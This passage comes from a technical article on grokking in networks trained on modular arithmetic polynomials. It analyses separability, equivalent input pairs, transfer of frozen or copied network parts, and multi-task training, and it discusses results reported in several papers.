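The rule is only meaningful if the sum has a limited range, because otherwise every possible table would fit it (derivation). For example, with g₁(a) = a and g₂(b) = 97b, the ordinary sum is different for every pair, so h could map each sum to the correct answer. The proposed rule uses the sum modulo p, which has only p possible values.

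This limit gives a test (derivation). If all p residues occur as answers, h must map each of the p possible sums to a different answer. Two values of a that give the same answer with one b must then have the same g₁, so they give the same answer with every b. a² + ab + b² fails this test because a = 1 and a = −1 both give 1 when b = 0, but give 3 and 1 when b = 1. The other three polynomials in the table also fail.

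Multiplication also fails the test, but only when zero is included, because 1 · 0 equals 2 · 0 while 1 · 1 and 2 · 1 differ. For nonzero residues, logarithms make it separable.

The length and degree of a polynomial, by contrast, seem to matter little. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the table for a + b modulo 97 and renamed its inputs and answers at random. Any table modulo a prime can be written as a polynomial, and the polynomial for one of the renamed tables has degree 190 and 9,118 of the 9,409 possible terms. Networks grokked ten renamed tables in all 30 runs. The researchers also trained networks on random tables in which each residue occurs once in every row and column. The polynomials for those tables are just as long, but in 24 runs held-out accuracy ended below 0.14%.

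### Products that fit the rule

Some polynomials with a cross term are multiplications in disguise:

ab + b = b(a + 1) and ab + a + b = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1.

For a = 3 and b = 4 modulo 7, the second formula gives 4 · 5 − 1. Adding the logarithms of 4 and 5 gives the product 6, as in the earlier example, and subtracting 1 gives 5. Both polynomials are therefore separable except where a factor is zero, which now happens when a + 1 or b + 1 is a multiple of p, or when b = 0 in ab + b.

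Furuta and colleagues' transformers grokked both ab + a + b and ab + b, but ab + a + b needed only 30% of the pairs, like multiplication, while ab + b needed 50%. The shared embedding may explain the gap, as it may for 2a + 3b (derivation). In ab + a + b, each input n acts as n + 1 in both positions, so the task is multiplication with the symbols renamed. In ab + b, n acts as n + 1 in the first position and as n in the second, so the embedding must store waves in both log(n + 1) and log n.

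The spectra also fit this account. Furuta and colleagues found that the embedding for ab + a + b uses all the ordinary frequencies, as the embedding for multiplication does, but also contains sines. Replacing n with n + 1 shifts each wave by one place, which turns a pure cosine into a mixture of cosine and sine (derivation).

### Why a² + ab + b² is different

Furuta and colleagues call a² + ab + b² non-factorizable, but modulo 97 it does factor:

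a² + ab + b² = (a − 35b)(a − 61b).

It is also a sum of two squares:

a² + ab + b² = (a + 49b)² + (5b)².

For a = 3 and b = 4, the answer is 9 + 12 + 16 = 37. The two factors are 57 and 50, and their product is 2850, which equals 37 modulo 97. The two squared numbers are 5 and 20, and their squares add up to 425, which also equals 37 modulo 97.

If the network received 57 and 50 as inputs, it would only have to multiply them, and if it received 5 and 20, it would only have to add their squares. Networks learn both tasks. But a − 35b, a − 61b and a + 49b each depend on both original inputs, so the network has to combine those inputs once before it can multiply or add squares.

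The polynomial a² + ab + b² is much harder to compute with waves than a² + b² (derivation). For a² + b², the angle-sum identity splits a wave in the answer into two products, each of a function of a and a function of b. For a² + ab + b², the angle also contains ωab. If the cosine and sine of this angle are combined into one complex number, as for the Gauss sums, writing it exactly takes 97 such products, all equally strong. A network that learns only multiplication can avoid this by using waves in the logarithm, but here the network must also add a² and b², and logarithms don't simplify that addition.

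### Powers of sums

The polynomial (a + b)² also has a cross term, but the polynomial is separable because the network can add first and then square. In Furuta and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 30% of the pairs grokked every power of a + b from the second to the seventh.

Gromov's formula fails for some inputs in this case because squaring is not invertible. For an invertible h, the formula gives each answer c the output weights that an adding network would give to the one sum that produces c. But modulo 7, for example, both 3 and 4 have the square 2. If the formula uses 3 as the root of 2, the network is right when a + b = 3 but not when a + b = 4.

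Modulo 97, the formula is therefore right for only 49 of the 97 possible sums, or 51% (derivation), which matches the accuracy Gromov reports for it. Gromov's trained network got 100%. Plots of the activity behind the network's answers show twice as many lines as plots for the formula, because it responds to both square roots.

The formula is easy to repair (derivation). Give answer c the sum of the output waves for all its roots:

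W(c) = Σ cos(ωs + φ₁ + φ₂), over every s with h(s) = c.

The wave for the actual sum then has no leftover phase, whichever root that sum is. Answers with no root get weight zero. This works for any h, but more roots add more noise, so the network may need more neurons.

Powers of a − b were harder. Furuta and colleagues' transformers needed to train on 50% of the pairs for (a − b)³ and 70% for (a − b)⁴. With less data, they reached only 85% to 92% accuracy on the fourth power. Both tasks are separable, so separability alone does not determine how much data a network needs.

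### Changing one term

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* tested its rule by making small changes to separable polynomials. The team trained perceptrons with 5,000 hidden neurons on half of the pairs. All the separable polynomials reached 100% on held-out pairs, while the changed versions did much worse:

| Separable polynomial | Change | Accuracy after the change, modulo 97 | Accuracy after the change, modulo 23 |
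|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | add ab | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | subtract a² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | subtract b | 72.32% | 2.64% |

Repeated cubes can account for the apparent exception, the 72.32% (derivation). The numbers a, 35a and 61a have the same cube modulo 97, because 35³ and 61³ both equal 1 modulo 97. With the same b, all three give the same answer. When half of the pairs are in the training set, a held-out pair has a 3/4 probability that at least one of its two equivalents is in the training set. A network that learns which values of a behave alike and memorizes everything else would get about 74% of held-out pairs right, allowing for a = 0, which has no equivalents.

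Modulo 23, different numbers always have different cubes, so this shortcut disappears and accuracy falls to 2.64%. The perceptron trained modulo 97 had probably not learned to compute the polynomial either.

### Success with most of the table

Equivalent pairs may also explain why networks learn a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab only from most of the table (derivation). The next table lists the pairs that always give the same answer as (a, b) and that a network can reach by renaming each input separately, with or without swapping their positions:

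| Polynomial modulo 97 | Equivalents of (a, b) |
|---|---|
| a² + ab + b² | (b, a), (−a, −b), (−b, −a) |
| a² + ab + b² + a | (b − 1, a + 1), (31 − a, 33 − b), (32 − b, 32 − a) |
| a³ + ab | (35a, 61b), (61a, 35b) |
| a³ + ab² + b | none |

Swapping a and b doesn't change a² + ab + b², so a network can answer a test pair correctly by remembering the reversed pair from training, as networks can for addition. This would explain most of the accuracy at the lower training fractions. It would give about 30% accuracy with 30% of the pairs used for training and about 70% with 70%, and Furuta and colleagues' transformers got 34% and 74%.

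The second polynomial in the table supports this explanation. It is the first polynomial with a replaced by a + 33 and b by b + 32, and with 65 subtracted from the result. It has just as many equivalent pairs, but a transformer cannot find them by ignoring the order of its inputs. Its accuracy was 4.8% with 30% of the data and 17% with 70%, compared with 34% and 74% for the first polynomial.

Suppose a network also learns that changing both signs leaves a² + ab + b² the same. Trained on 73% of the pairs, it would reach about 97.5% accuracy through symmetry and memorization, close to the 97% that Gromov reported. Trained on more than 95%, it would get almost every held-out pair right. Gromov also saw a large gap between the training loss and the held-out loss, and concluded that the network had not learned all the right features. Furuta and colleagues' threshold of 80% is open to the same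 doubt, because symmetry and memorization would give about 99% accuracy there.

It is unclear whether networks find this equivalence. Changing the signs of both a and b also leaves (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² unchanged, but the perceptron trained on half of the table got only 3.93% right. Networks may need more data to find this equivalence, because it is harder to discover that two pairs of symbols behave alike than that two symbols do.

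Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on 90% of the pairs grokked a³ + ab modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113. The failure modulo 59 surprised them, since a smaller modulus has fewer pairs to learn. The equivalents could explain these results, because they exist for a³ + ab only if some residue other than 1 has the cube 1. This requires a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, as 97 does, while 59 and 113 leave 2. Modulo 97, a held-out pair has a 99% chance of having at least one equivalent in the training set.

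If this is right, networks should also grok a³ + ab modulo 61, 73 and 103, but fail modulo 71, 83 and 101. Nobody seems to have run this test. A reason for caution is that transformers trained on 80% of the pairs got only 16% accuracy, when they could have reached 96% by using equivalent pairs. For the explanation to hold, they would have to discover the equivalence quite suddenly between the two training fractions.

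The polynomial a³ + ab² + b has no equivalent pairs, which fits its record as the most stubborn of the four.

### A network assembled from parts

Good weights for the hard polynomials do exist. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* wrote some down by connecting the constructed networks for multiplication and addition. For 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³, the assembled network works in three steps:

1. Three multiplication perceptrons with 500 hidden neurons each compute a⁴b, a²b² and ab³, using waves in the logarithm.
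2. A softmax, which magnifies the differences between scores, turns each result into a vector that is almost one-hot.
3. An addition perceptron with 2,000 neurons and a cubing activation adds the results with the coefficients 2, 1 and 3, using waves in the residue.

The team tested three such polynomials modulo 97 and modulo 23, and the assembled network got every pair right. According to the paper, neither perceptrons nor transformers can learn these polynomials through ordinary training.

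A network computing a² + ab + b² would also need what the second step does (derivation). A nearly one-hot vector identifies a residue without relying on particular waves, so the next part of the network can use a different basis: logarithms for multiplication and the residues themselves for addition.

The assembled network has more layers than the perceptrons that failed, but a single hidden layer could also store the whole table (derivation). Each pair gets its own ReLU neuron, with weight 1 for its own a and its own b and weight −1 for every other input. The neuron then responds only to that pair, and its output weight can supply the right answer. Modulo 97, this takes 9,409 neurons. Training on part of the table cannot find all these weights, however, because the training data does not include the answers for the missing pairs.

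Networks behave differently when they cannot represent a task. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) studied perceptrons that receive each residue as a point on a circle and raise complex numbers to a fixed power k. These networks can produce only k + 1 different waves, however wide they are. They could not fit even the training pairs for ab or a² + b². Whether a task needed only the available waves correctly predicted the outcome in 99.8% of 585 runs.

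Kam and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on the same tasks. These networks memorized every training set and generalized late on the harder tasks. The perceptrons that failed the paired tests also got every training pair right, so they had enough capacity to fit the data.

### Is separability necessary or sufficient?

Networks can generalize on a polynomial that is not separable. Power and colleagues' transformers generalized on the task of computing a/b if b is odd and a − b if b is even, which is a polynomial because every operation table modulo a prime can be written as one. This task is also one of the eight that Shehper and Vaswani's networks grokked from half of the data.

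This task cannot be separable (derivation). In a separable task with invertible h, changing b only shifts the sum by a fixed amount, and two shifts give the same result in either order. Here, changing from one even b to another shifts the answer, while changing from one odd b to another multiplies it, and the result of combining a shift with a multiplication depends on their order. Each half of the task is separable on its own, though, and b is a separate symbol, so the network can learn which half applies to each b.

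Whether a network generalizes on a polynomial also depends on its training. Furuta and colleagues found that a network generalizes better on a² + ab + b² when it is trained on a² + b² and (a + b)² at the same time.

Separability seems sufficient if the network gets enough data. The network needed at most 70% of the pairs to grok each separable polynomial that Furuta and colleagues tested. With 30%, it failed on several, including 2a + b, where it reached 3.1% accuracy, so the rule's prediction of 100% accuracy cannot hold at every training fraction.

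*Grokking Modular Polynomials* left a proof for future work, and Gu and colleagues have since proved a related result. They study the networks with the smallest possible weights that answer every training pair correctly by a fixed margin, because weight decay should push training toward such networks. Their theorem covers addition in any finite commutative group. If the fraction of pairs used for training stays fixed, even the least accurate of these networks approaches 100% accuracy on held-out pairs as the group grows.

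Their result extends to every renaming of inputs and answers, so it covers separable tasks in which g₁, g₂ and h are all invertible, such as multiplication without zero (derivation). It does not cover a² + b² or (a + b)², because squaring can map different numbers to the same value. It also does not prove that training reaches the smallest weights, or give a minimum size for the modulus.

Gu and colleagues also proved that no learning method can generalize on most tables in which each residue occurs once per row and column, because the training entries reveal too little about the rest. That argument does not apply to a² + ab + b², because a quadratic polynomial in two variables has only six coefficients, and a method that looked for quadratics could find the right one from six well-chosen pairs (derivation). The training pairs contain far more information than those six would, but ordinary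 training does not extract it.

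## Can parts trained on one operation serve another?

A network assembled by hand can compute 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ because its parts for multiplication and addition fit together. Researchers have also moved parts between trained networks, which can show whether two tasks share a mechanism. If the tasks use the same circuit but encode their inputs differently, the body between one network's embedding and its output table should work for the other task, but that network's embedding should not.

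In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, as in their tests with subtraction, Furuta and colleagues froze part of a network that had grokked addition or multiplication and trained the rest on the other operation. With small training sets, a frozen body from addition sped up grokking on multiplication, and vice versa, but frozen embeddings from either operation hindered grokking on the other.

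### Why logarithms predict this pattern

The angle-sum identities hold whatever the angles represent (derivation). A body that performs addition maps points at angles α and β to a point at α + β, and the embedding sets the angle for each residue. For multiplication, a new embedding can place each residue according to its logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, 4 and 5 have logarithms 4 and 5 to base 3, so they sit at 4/6 and 5/6 of a turn, or 240° and 300°. These angles add to 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is where the correct product, 6, sits.

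The adding body does not fit multiplication perfectly. Modulo 97, it was trained on angles that are multiples of 1/97 of a turn, while multiplication needs multiples of 1/96. But the trained angles are only 3.7° apart, so each new angle is within 1.9° of a trained one. Zero has no logarithm and therefore no angle, but only 2% of pairs contain a zero, so a network could get all of those wrong and still reach 98% accuracy.

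An embedding from addition is much less useful for multiplication (also a derivation). By the Gauss sums, a wave in the logarithm spreads evenly over all 48 ordinary frequencies, so if the embedding contains five key frequencies, they hold only about a tenth of the wave's strength. A random embedding is better because its 97 vectors have 128 entries each and are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can recover any wave from them. This fits the team's results, in which networks grokked multiplication with a frozen random embedding but not with a frozen embedding from addition.

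Furuta and colleagues suggest instead that the two bodies are interchangeable because both operations are symmetric, but their results on polynomials fit the explanation from logarithms better.

### Frozen parts on polynomials

The team repeated the test on 16 polynomials modulo 97. For some of these, the table gives the smallest training fraction from which networks grokked. "Never" means that the networks failed even with 90% of the pairs.

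| Task | Nothing frozen | Addition embedding | Multiplication embedding | Addition body | Multiplication body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | never | 30% | 30% |
| 2a + 3b | 40% | 30% | never | 30% | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| ab − b | 50% | never | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| a² − b | 40% | 40% | never | 30% | 30% |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| (a − b)² | 30% | 30% | 90% | never | never |
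| a² − b² | 30% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | never | never | never |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | 70% | never | never |
| a³ + ab | 90% | never | never | never | never |

In the first four rows, the addition embedding helps with 2a + b and 2a + 3b but prevents grokking on ab + b and ab − b, while the multiplication embedding does the reverse. The addition and multiplication bodies hardly differ. They have the same threshold on five of six tasks (these four, plus 2a − b and 2a − 3b) and differ by one step on the other.

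A shared way of combining angles fits these results better than symmetry does. Both bodies helped with all six of these tasks, none of which is symmetric, and neither body worked on the symmetric polynomial a² + ab + b² at any training fraction.

The addition embedding also works for 2a + b, but the reason is less obvious (derivation). To produce an answer wave of a given frequency, the network needs a wave in a with twice that frequency. Five frequencies chosen at random from 48 contain, on average, only 0.4 pairs in which one is double the other, so the other layers probably have to make the missing waves. Attention could make them by multiplying a weight that depends on a by a vector that depends on a, because the square of a wave contains a wave of twice the frequency. The network may therefore reuse the embedding but not the exact steps of addition.

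Furuta and colleagues conclude that frozen parts rarely help with higher-degree polynomials and can even prevent grokking. For the addition embedding, however, the effect depends more on whether the task uses only a fixed linear combination of the inputs, such as 2a + 3b or a + b, than on its degree (derivation). Nine of the 16 tasks are of this kind, including (a + b)³ and the other powers. The addition embedding never raised the threshold on these nine, but it raised the threshold or prevented grokking on five of the other seven.

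The results for bodies are harder to interpret. Networks with the addition embedding grokked (a + b)³ from 30% of the pairs, but networks with the addition body never did, even though cubing a sum does not change the addition itself. Perhaps this body adds correctly but passes on too few waves for the task (derivation). Five frequencies provide only ten numbers, and the output table would have to use them to recognize groups of three sums with the same cube.

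Only some of the tasks with minus signs caused trouble. Neither body ever worked for a − b, (a − b)² or (a − b)³, and both raised the threshold for a² − b². But networks with either body grokked 2a − b, 2a − 3b and a² − b from 30% of the pairs. In all four difficult tasks, both inputs undergo the same transformation before the subtraction, so only the sign distinguishes their roles (derivation). With so few seeds, this pattern is only suggestive.

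### Transfer without freezing

Freezing a part's weights makes its origin easy to trace but prevents it from adapting to the new network. More recent studies copied weights and then trained them further.

For some tasks, a suitable embedding removes most of the difficulty. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) compared four embeddings in perceptrons that add modulo 113. Networks with one-hot vectors generalized long after they had memorized the training pairs, while those with an embedding made of waves memorized and generalized at the same time.

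Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, tested every combination of parts. One-layer transformers first learned a + b modulo 113. Jia then copied their embedding, body or output table into new networks that learned 2a + b from 20% of the pairs. A run succeeded if its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed at or above 90% for 1,000 steps, and runs ended after 30,000 steps. The averages below count those 1,000 steps, and they count a failed run as 30,000:

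| Copied parts | Successful runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| body | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| output table | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| embedding and output table | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| embedding and body | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| body and output table | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| all three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

Reusing the body helped only when at least one of the tables was reused with it. If both tables are new, nothing in the network fixes the directions the body has learned to use, but if one is reused, the other can adjust to it (derivation).

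This further weakens the evidence from the negative results for frozen bodies, which could not adapt to the new embedding and output table they were always given. The successes of Furuta and colleagues are therefore more informative, although their networks were trained on more pairs and for more steps.

Jia's results also depended on the number of layers and the size of the copied weights. In two-layer transformers, copying only the body and output table was no longer enough. Only 2 of 12 runs reached 95% accuracy within 10,000 steps, while all 12 did when Jia also copied the embedding. Jia normally rescaled the copied weights to the size of fresh ones. Without rescaling, networks given only the old embedding needed 18,033 steps instead of 4,221.

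A body trained on addition can help with subtraction if it is free to change. In another experiment, Jia trained transformers on pictures of two handwritten digits, first to add the digits modulo 10 and then to subtract them. Networks that kept all their parts from addition reached the target accuracy on subtraction after 158 steps on average, compared with 400 for networks that kept everything except the body and 1,421 for networks that started from scratch. So frozen addition bodies probably fail on subtraction at least partly because they are frozen.

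*Grokking Can Be Steered* retrained whole perceptrons that had learned addition modulo 31. They reached 90% accuracy on subtraction after 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,410 from scratch. On multiplication, they were slower than networks trained from scratch, taking 1,800 passes instead of 1,200. The first-layer weights of a perceptron act as an embedding, so these networks started with the wrong waves for multiplication (derivation). Frozen embeddings likewise hindered transfer between addition and multiplication.

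But fast transfer does not prove that the network reuses the old circuit for the new task. About a third of the neurons in these perceptrons were nearly unused after training on addition. When the researchers removed such neurons, accuracy on addition stayed the same, but learning subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652. Much of the head start therefore came from spare neurons that were available for the new task.

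### Training on several operations at once

Joint training is a different test because the network has to find weights that work for every task. When Furuta and colleagues trained one transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, it did not grok from 30% of the pairs, although that is enough for each task alone. With more data it learned all three, but accuracy rose more slowly on multiplication than on the other two. The researchers suspect that the representations conflict. Under the discrete-logarithm account, this may be because the single embedding has to store waves in the residue for addition and subtraction, and waves in its logarithm for multiplication (derivation).

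Some combinations helped. Training on addition together with ab + b promoted grokking, and adding a² + b² and (a + b)² to the training data improved generalization on a² + ab + b². The three quadratic polynomials are closely related (derivation):

a² + ab + b² = ½ [(a² + b²) + (a + b)²].

For a = 3 and b = 4, the two easier answers are 25 and 49, and their average is 37, the right answer. A network could in principle compute both and average them, but it would then need another addition.

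A simpler possibility is that the easier tasks teach the network two symmetries that all three polynomials share, swapping a and b and changing the signs of both (derivation). If the network memorized the 30% of pairs used for training and applied both symmetries, it would get about 66% of held-out pairs right on a² + ab + b² without learning to compute it. With swapping alone, it would get about 30%.

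The cubic combinations were less successful. Training on (a + b)³ improved accuracy on a³ + ab and a³ + ab² + b, but accuracy levelled off before reaching 100%. Symmetry could explain this difference as well (derivation). The equivalent pairs of a³ + ab are not equivalent under (a + b)³, so training on (a + b)³ cannot help the network learn them, and a³ + ab² + b has no equivalent pairs.

### A shared network for addition, multiplication and x² + y²

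Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, gave each task its own output layer on top of a shared two-layer transformer. The network trained on half of the pairs modulo 97 for addition, multiplication and x² + y² together. The table gives the step at which each task first reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs, at the strongest weight decay:

| Random seed | Multiplication | x² + y² | Addition |
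|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 137 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 2024 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |

(In the later paper on weight updates, Xu lists the steps for seed 42 next to the wrong tasks.)

Xu attributes the order to the multiplicative structure that x² + y² shares with multiplication. But at four weaker weight decay settings, that strict order appeared in only 3 of 12 runs, and the tasks often grokked at almost the same time. Multiplication came first, or tied for first, in 14 of the 15 runs overall.

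Sharing also made every task slower (derivation). The average number of steps rose from about 2,900 in Xu's single-task networks to 21,100 for addition, from 2,600 to 15,300 for multiplication, and from 1,900 to 18,400 for x² + y². The task x² + y², which supposedly benefits from the other two, was the fastest alone and slowed down the most, by a factor of almost ten.

The output layers' weights reveal little about what the tasks share. Xu compared them across tasks, found cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.008, and inferred that the layers read the tasks' answers from separate directions. But each layer has 12,416 weights, and two unrelated lists of that many random numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.009 in magnitude (derivation).

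The better evidence for reuse comes from Xu's analysis of how networks respond to small changes along their main update directions. The table compares x² + y² in a network of its own and in the shared network:

| Measure for x² + y² | Trained alone | Trained with addition and multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest frequency | 17 | 26 |
| Share of the response at frequency 26 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Extra variation explained by combining both kinds of wave | 0.024 | 0.043 |

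Frequency 26 was also the leading frequency in a network that Xu trained on addition alone. Xu concludes that the shared network partly reuses its addition circuit for x² + y². This is plausible, since Gromov's weights for a sum of squares also reuse the addition mechanism. If every frequency were equally likely, the chance of such a match would be only about 1 in 48 (derivation).

The evidence is still limited. The reference frequency comes from a different network, so the comparison assumes that the shared network also adds with frequency 26. Four fifths of the response lies at other frequencies, and the spectra come from a single seed. Even in the shared network, combining waves in a + b with waves in the logarithms explains less than 5% more of the variation than the better of the two alone. Training x² + y² with only addition, and then with only multiplication, would show which task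 the frequency comes from. Xu proposes this experiment but has not yet run it.
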